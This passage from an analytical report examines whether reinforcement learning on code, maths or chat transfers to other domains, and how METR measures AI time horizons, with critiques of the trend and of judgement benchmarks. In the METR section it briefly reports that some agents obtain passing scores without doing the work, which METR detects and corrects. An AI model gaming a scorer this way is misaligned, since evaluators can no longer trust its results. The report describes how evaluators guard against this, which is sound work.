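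The base version's one large gain probably has a similar cause. Its score on the logic grids rose from almost zero to 31.2%, about what the instruct version scored before any training on code. Training on one set of maths problems also raised the base version's score, to 21.5%. A model that improves this much after training on something else could most likely solve many of the puzzles already and had to learn how to present a solution.

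Another experiment in the paper shows how much presentation can matter. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the instruct version on logic puzzles, then tested it on MATH500 with two different standard wordings around each question. It scored 73.2% with the wording used in training and 1.8% with the other. A change of a few points after training on a single subject may therefore be weak evidence of a change in reasoning.

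Mixing subjects in training avoids much of the damage. After training on both maths and code, the base version averaged 47.2% on maths and 75.1% on code, almost the same as the copies trained on each subject alone (47.5% and 74.0%). But training it on maths and puzzles without code cut its coding average from 67.5% to 44.9%. Commercial developers usually train on several subjects, as Amazon did, so losses like these may never appear in a released model.

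### Separating the questions from the reward

All these reinforcement learning experiments used tests with right answers, even in law and medicine. Open-ended conversation is harder to study because developers normally train models for it with different questions and a different reward. If a maths-trained model converses worse than a chat-trained one, either difference could be the reason. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the questions and the reward separately.

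They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had been through initial training only. Each copy practised on 5,000 questions, with the same algorithm and the same number of passes. The questions came from one of three pools:

- competition maths
- questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering
- chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

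The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer automatically, or from a reward model. Chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model can score them.

The table gives results on four benchmarks. MATH500 tests maths, and HumanEval tests writing short programs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist mainly of open-ended requests, and a judge model compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model. Their scores are win rates, and AlpacaEval's is adjusted for reply length.

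| Questions | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

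The type of training made little difference to MATH500 scores but a large difference to scores on open-ended tasks. Training on chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned maths, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on maths problems. On AlpacaEval, the copy trained on maths with a verifier scored 29.9, while the copy trained on chat with a reward model scored 61.2.

Training on verifiable questions improved the model's open-ended answers, raising its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on chat raised it from 4.3 to 61.2, more than twice the gain. More training on verifiable questions doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 46 times as many of them, scored 30.3.

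Both the questions and the reward contribute to the difference. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the questions were about maths, but 12.7 when they covered many subjects. With the reward model, switching from maths questions to chat requests added 26.9 points. Maths questions probably help less because correct replies to them are much alike, so the reward model's scores provide little to learn from.

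Some of the improvement from maths practice may come from learning to finish an answer. The untrained model hit the length limit on about a quarter of the Arena-Hard requests, while the copy that practised maths with a verifier hit it on only 3.2%. Yin and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Maths practice with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat practice raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Released chat models can also hold a conversation already, so the Llama result is probably the better guide to how more verifiable practice would affect them.

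The gains on code show the same contrast. Training on maths questions with a verifier raised the Qwen model's HumanEval score by 24.4 points, though almost none of the questions involved programming, but raised Llama's by only 1.8. The MATH500 gains came partly from better reasoning, not just better presentation. In the Qwen model, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of the problems, while formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

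Training on tasks with verifiable answers can also undo some of the gains from chat training. When training on maths with a verifier followed chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although the Arena-Hard score barely changed. With questions from many subjects instead of maths, the drop was less than a point. Training on maths first and chat second, roughly the order in Amazon's recipe, gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run (83.2) but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

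The main result held when Yin and colleagues changed the model size and the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval scores were 35.6 after training on maths with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores in the same order, 8.9 and 21.9 for the smaller model. But they trained models on maths, not code, used no model above 8 billion parameters, and tested single replies without tools. Training on code might affect conversation in much the same way, but this experiment can't confirm it.

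### From coding agents to other agents

Agents might be different, because a coding agent learns habits, such as searching before it edits and checking its work, that ought to be useful in other jobs. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on software tasks alone, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%. It then tested the model on other kinds of agent work.

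The gains elsewhere were much smaller. On WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on working websites such as shops and forums, the score rose from 15.8% to 17.0%. On BrowseComp-Plus, where it answers questions by searching a collection of documents, the score rose from 18.1% to 19.4%. Each gain is about ten more successes in over 800 tasks, which chance could easily produce. On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to coding, the score rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, or two more tasks out of 80.

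During training, the agent came to search more and take more steps. This habit carried over to BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent averaged 4.6 steps per question, up from 3.7, but it was hardly more likely to find the answer. As in the Surge AI coding experiment, even these gains could come from reinforcement learning in general.

According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for coding agents also improved the company's model at other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. This fits the broad transfer that optimists expect, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because Xiaomi was building a model for release and the training may have included more than code.

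### From office work to coding

The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction is better. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on office work and tested it on software projects. As mentioned earlier, the model ran formal tests far more often after this training. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and command lines, but no software engineering. The researchers first trained the model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then trained it on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.

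Afterwards, it solved 26.3% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, up from 20.5%, a gain of about 42 tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. It also gained 3.5 to 9.6 points on three tests of tool use. The largest of those gains, on Toolathlon, is the least informative about transfer, because Toolathlon inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools. On 40 office tasks that the team had kept out of training, its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

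Mehta and colleagues compared runs from before and after training and found similar changes in office work and in code. In both, the trained model was better at keeping to the original goal while fixing a smaller problem. In a course-scheduling task, the untrained model identified that only second-level courses were allowed, but then chose a first-level course while correcting the number of credits. In a coding task, it was told to change a behaviour, but restored the old one when it found an outdated test that required it. The trained model identified the test as outdated. Its changes on SWE-Bench Pro were also smaller, adding an average of 112 lines, compared with 416 before training.

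As in the Surge AI coding experiment, the team picked these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved. There are other reasons for caution:

- The model may have copied useful coding habits from Kimi K2.6 in the imitation stage, and Mehta and colleagues did not test the two stages separately.
- For low-scoring attempts, the reward gave credit for using tools and ending normally, so part of the gain may come from attempting and finishing more tasks.
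- They trained only one model, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. A gap of 42 tasks is larger than luck on individual tasks would usually produce, but that says nothing about variation between training runs.

Surge AI ran both this work and the coding experiment that raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 4.7 points. That model started at 60.1%, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Still, practice on office tasks produced about as large a gain as practice on coding, which suggests that general habits of agent work account for part of both.

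### How much carries over, and in which direction

In these experiments, other kinds of practice helped coding at least as reliably as coding practice helped other tasks. Practice on office work helped with software projects, and maths practice usually helped with short programs. Chat practice helped the Qwen model on HumanEval about as much as maths practice did, although about a quarter of the chat requests were about technology and computing. Code practice had mixed effects on maths and logic, and its effect on web browsing was too small to distinguish from chance. Its effect on law, medicine and finance varied by model, with no consistent gain.

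Very roughly, the gains that carried over to other tasks were between a twelfth and a half of the gains from direct practice. The *SkyRL-Agent* model's gains on web browsing and document search were about a twelfth of its gain on software repair. The office-trained model's gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about a third of its gain on unseen office tasks. On AlpacaEval, the small Qwen model gained a little under half as much from practising maths with a verifier as from practising chat, while Llama gained only about a sixth as much.

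None of these reinforcement learning experiments trained a model on code and then graded its open-ended writing, so they don't show whether a better coding model will also be a better writer. None used a leading model either. Apart from Xiaomi's model, the largest was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which, before training, solved about a fifth of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models now pass 80%. Transfer could be greater in stronger models with more varied training, or smaller if those models already have the habits that produced the gains here.

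## How is the length of task a model can finish measured?

Nearly all the results so far are percentages on individual benchmarks. Five points on SWE-Bench Pro and five points on WebArena are different amounts of ability, with no known way to convert between them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a unit that has meaning outside any single benchmark. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Most of the team worked at METR, which has continued the series of measurements.

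The graph of these horizons became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, and many people share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce. The horizons measure something narrower than the ability to replace office workers.

### Timing people and running agents

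METR starts with tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

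METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success, and that an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7.

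People typically make about four attempts at each task, but some are so hard that nearly everyone fails them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis from UC Berkeley, that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the current tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

Next, METR prepares the agent by trying out harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. Some agents get a passing score without doing the work, so language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

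That leaves METR with a list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. A larger b means a sharper fall from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The fitting software finds the h and b that best match the results. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a single task.

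Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a steepness of 0.7. An 8-hour task is twice as long as the horizon, and 2^0.7 is about 1.62, so the model's chance of success is 1/2.62, or about 38%, only 12 percentage points lower than at the horizon. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so (t/240)^0.7 must equal 0.25. That makes t about 33 minutes, so a model with a four-hour horizon would fail one in five tasks that take a person about half an hour.

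Real models show similar gaps. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which correspond to a steepness of about 0.8.

The S-shaped formula is a convenience and doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down on longer work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted this curve and one of a different shape to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, since the horizon depends on whose times are used and which tasks are included.

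### What a horizon does not tell you

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in 20 minutes.

The 50% is an average over tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon. In six tries at each task, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on every try, it would fail all six on only about 2% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. All of a model's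 runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent draws from the fitted curve.

An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an employee's job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced employee already knows the code, the customers and past discussions. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

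Many users would want something closer to a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because flaws in the tasks would matter more. If even 2% of the short tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99% without cheating. The 80% horizon has followed a trend similar to the 50% one, and METR expects the same at higher reliability levels.

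### From two seconds to a working week

The original results, published in March 2025, began with GPT-2, from 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. That 1,500-fold increase is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or one about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a curve that rises faster than an exponential, but both fitted the data much worse than an exponential did.

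METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, changed the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Many of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR then measured 14 of the 33 earlier models again. These are some of the results, with the 95% interval for the new figures:

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Interval | Change |
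|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 | +11% |

In early January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's authors, gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as an example. By the end of the month, the figure was 5 hours 20 minutes, though the model itself hadn't changed.

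METR had also moved to new software for running the tests. To isolate its effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, but the other three changed by less than a fifth. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and to chance.

The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things, but it considers the better tasks worth that drawback. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the versions share 155 tasks and so are not independent replications. Their agreement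 is therefore weaker confirmation than it may appear.

Within weeks, the new suite was also becoming too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally, because the best models scored so high that the benchmark could barely separate them. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR leaves models above that threshold out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same in its projections.

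The formula helps explain the limit. With a steepness of 0.7, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 62% of 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 73%. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. If they all took exactly 8 hours, the two models would differ by about three tasks, and a few lucky runs or one broken scorer could hide that difference.

In METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new test suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that depend more on judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human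 Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress has been close to the top of that range, although the tasks have changed since the forecast.

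A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Small differences in d matter a great deal:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original tasks, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
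| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Newsroom America and Faisal both give the original graph's doubling time as about four months, but that is closer to version 1.1's figure for models since 2023. The November doubling time is about 110 days, which is shorter than version 1.1's figure since 2023 but longer than its figure since 2024, so whether it marks a further acceleration depends on which of the two it is compared with.

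Progress since 2024 has clearly been faster than the seven-month trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. So far, the doubling time is 3.6 months, still far below seven.

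Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year requires 5.6 more doublings. That would take 20 months at the November rate and more than three years at the original one, if either rate held.

### Is a task that takes ten times as long always that much harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was from which models solved it and how often, then fitted a curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, without requiring it to be straight.

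The line is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that an average 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than an average 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. The curved line predicted better than the straight one on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the two lines nearly coincide.

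The criticism therefore hardly affects the latest values in the data, but it does affect the start of the recent trend. Growth since 2023 looks faster partly because the GPT-4 figures are lower in version 1.1. Both figures fall in the range where the time a task takes humans is the weakest indicator of its difficulty, so a trend that starts from them depends partly on where the fitting method places them in that range.

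Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score that needs no conversion into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduce METR's graph. So METR's figures track ability well even where the minutes are misleading. The match also shows that whether growth looks exponential depends on the unit. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with ability, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours.

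They studied tasks of up to about 30 hours and see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond that. If it has another flat stretch between, say, a week and a month, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving if the line turns steep. METR's longer tasks will need the same check.

### How much depends on the human times?

METR's standard calculation treats every human time as exact, whether it comes from several people or from one expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in these times, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version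 of the analysis.

The trend is much more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. If the error is a factor of 2.3 in either direction, Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon could be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. At recent rates of growth, horizons grow by that factor in four to five months.

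METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be too short or too long. They may be too short because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who gave up or ran out of time would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors don't know the projects as well as people who work on them every day.

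An error that grows or shrinks with task length would also change the doubling time. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would be shorter than a typical professional's. Recent models' horizons would then be too low relative to older models', and true growth would be faster than METR reports. The public data can't settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

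*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to reduce the need for human timing. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many models, then converts difficulty into human time. It finds that horizons double about every six months, which is slower than in METR's recent figures, and that leading models from 2025 reach 50% success on tasks of roughly 1 to 2.5 hours. These estimates depend on an accurate conversion, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could be a problem here too.

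### Few long tasks and familiar topics

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which are now needed to measure the best models. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. The extra tasks still made the result for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the top of its interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

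METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most of the original tasks took contractors 8 hours or less and that METR must build much longer ones. Measuring how long people take on these will be hard, since several people would each have to spend a week or more on a single task.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the high values come only from bad estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra also points to agents that have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Such projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. But these projects were very well specified and were not chosen at random.

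Another weakness is that the topics of METR's tasks are public. To get a longer horizon, a developer can train a model on similar problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity without seeing METR's own tasks. The horizon would then rise faster than the model's ability at other long work. METR keeps some tasks private, and when it tests openly available models through outside companies, it uses only companies that agree not to retain data. These measures protect against contamination, but not against practice on similar tasks. The models in the Django study gained on their target benchmark in much this way, while many of their other coding scores fell.

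### Does the trend hold in everyday work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimated that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The figure from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes (133 times shorter), and Google's was about 9 minutes (177 times shorter).

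Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than from a METR measurement. That conversion adds uncertainty. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also be impossible for any model, an objection Naam discusses. But it would take a very large error to explain a 133-fold gap, and METR's own findings also support the existence of a gap. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and agents did worse on messier ones.

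A constant gap would not change the doubling time, just as a constant error in the human times does not. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at everyday research work. Four months at one company is too short to establish a trend, especially because the mix of tasks staff give to agents may change as the agents improve.

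## Is progress slower where results are hard to check?

METR's tasks come mostly from software work, which is unusually easy to check and train on, so the trend might not hold elsewhere. METR's July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, extended the measure to maths, science questions, competitive programming, operating a computer, driving and a few other areas.

### Time horizons outside METR's own tasks

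The study used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. METR worked backwards from each model's score to the horizon that would produce it. Where a benchmark gave separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons came out within a factor of two of the original figures, and usually within 25%.

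Science questions, contest maths and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months, so METR's software tasks were not an outlier. The median doubling time across domains was about four months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

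These results provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. Computer-use benchmarks are easy to score, and anyone can count how often a driver has to take over from a self-driving car. Yet computer use had by far the shorter horizons of the two, and self-driving had the slowest growth, so something besides checking must have held them back. In OSWorld, where an agent operates a computer by looking at images of the screen, the benchmark's creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often when the agent's plan was sound. Horizons were also short in WebArena, where inaccurate clicking is a less convincing explanation because the agent can read the underlying structure of a web page.

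Progress has long varied widely among tasks whose results are easy to check. Computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016, although the winner is equally easy to determine in both games.

METR warns that the choice of benchmarks could make progress look faster and more uniform than it is. Tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on, and researchers may build benchmarks in subjects where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks hardly test.

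Some of the human times were rough as well. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa of METR used 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on how long he remembered similar problems taking him when he was preparing for job interviews. For a set of contest maths problems, he timed himself on 28 and got 24 right. A constant error in these times would not change the doubling times, but the study's trends were fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

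Time horizons aren't meaningful in some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That wouldn't mean the model could do 17 hours of skilled work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job in the SWE-Lancer benchmark didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Time horizons may also be a poor measure of judgement. Choosing a research project can take an afternoon and still be harder, for a person or a model, than the week of programming that follows.

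### Behind by two years, or falling further behind?

If two domains have the same doubling time, a gap between their horizons converts into a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A domain with horizons 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or 24 months at four months per doubling. METR's range of 40 to 100 times corresponds to 21 to 27 months, which matches its description of computer use as about two years behind.

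Now suppose that the weaker domain's horizon doubles every six months while the stronger one's still doubles every four. In two years, the stronger domain's horizon grows 64-fold and the weaker one's only 16-fold, so the gap widens from a factor of 64 to a factor of 256. The weaker domain falls further behind even though it is improving quickly enough for anyone who uses a model for that work to notice.

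In both cases, the weaker domain is now where the stronger one was 24 months ago, so "two years behind" is a fair description. But it will need 24 months to reach the stronger domain's present level in the first case and 36 in the second. The past delay predicts how long this will take only if both domains improve at the same rate.

Computer use offers a way to test this. In March 2025, models had a time horizon of about two minutes on computer use, about 50 times shorter than their roughly 100 minutes on METR's software tasks. If the computer-use horizon has doubled every four months since then, it should now be about 75 minutes; if it has doubled every six months, it should be about 23 minutes. These are projections, and the original figure was uncertain, since METR had little data on domains with short horizons and could not tell whether they would catch up or stagnate.

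Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than ones that take 2 minutes. If the same is true of computer tasks, the measured horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement in the model.

Some evidence suggests that rates of progress diverged after reasoning models appeared. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and maths, and it warns that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI thinks this may be because WeirdML V2 tests models without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed.

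### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Press accounts of the first task seem to contradict each other, and sometimes themselves. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR labels "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal puts the negative result slightly differently, writing that none of the evaluations was good enough for METR to use in its research. The simplest explanation is that the bar is lower than the standard for adopting an evaluation. A design can be competent and still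 need too much work, or measure something METR has no use for. The summary of Faisal's article is harder to reconcile with METR's label, because it states that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

Going from clearly below a bar to borderline above it in a year is real progress, but the labels don't show whether the change amounts to one doubling or five. The suite also has few judgement tasks, and most of its human times are estimates. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

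LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, has a longer record on a task much like METR's philosophical one. It compares experts' and models' scores for more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. According to Todd, models have improved steadily for three years and will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. He reports similar results from another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments.

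LMCA is the best evidence here for steady progress on something that seems impossible to check. But it tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, which may be easier than producing one. It also treats the experts' scores as correct, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. And once a thousand expert scores exist, a developer can train models to predict such scores, which makes the task more verifiable than most of the philosophical work it represents.

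TasteVal measures "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model being tested designs experiments to find the best way to reach a goal, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular job. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power. Todd reports that performance on the benchmark began improving faster around the start of 2026, about when AI research itself began to speed up.

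TasteVal shows that a skill people describe as intuition can improve quickly, but each of its tasks ends with a number that shows how well the experiments worked. A researcher deciding which problem is worth a year of effort gets no such number, or gets it years later. TasteVal therefore shows fast progress on judgement where results are clear, although judgement is often needed where they are not. On METR's evaluation-design task, which has no right answer and no score that a computer can calculate, the best models are only borderline.

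Legal work lies in between. Harvey LAB is a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The improvement looks large, though a growth rate can't be calculated from a starting score of zero. GPT-5.4 would have scored zero whether it nearly completed many tasks or made no progress. The two figures may also come from different versions of the benchmark, because Todd takes the March result from a leaderboard labelled version 1 and the November result from one without that label.

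Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. In finance, he cites Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January, Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage", but four months later he said that agents were taking hours or days to do work that had taken highly trained staff weeks or months. This is evidence that the models have become useful to people who pay for them, but it doesn't show how fast the models' legal or financial judgement is improving, since a small gain in reliability can turn a tool that nobody trusts into one that many firms buy.

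### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

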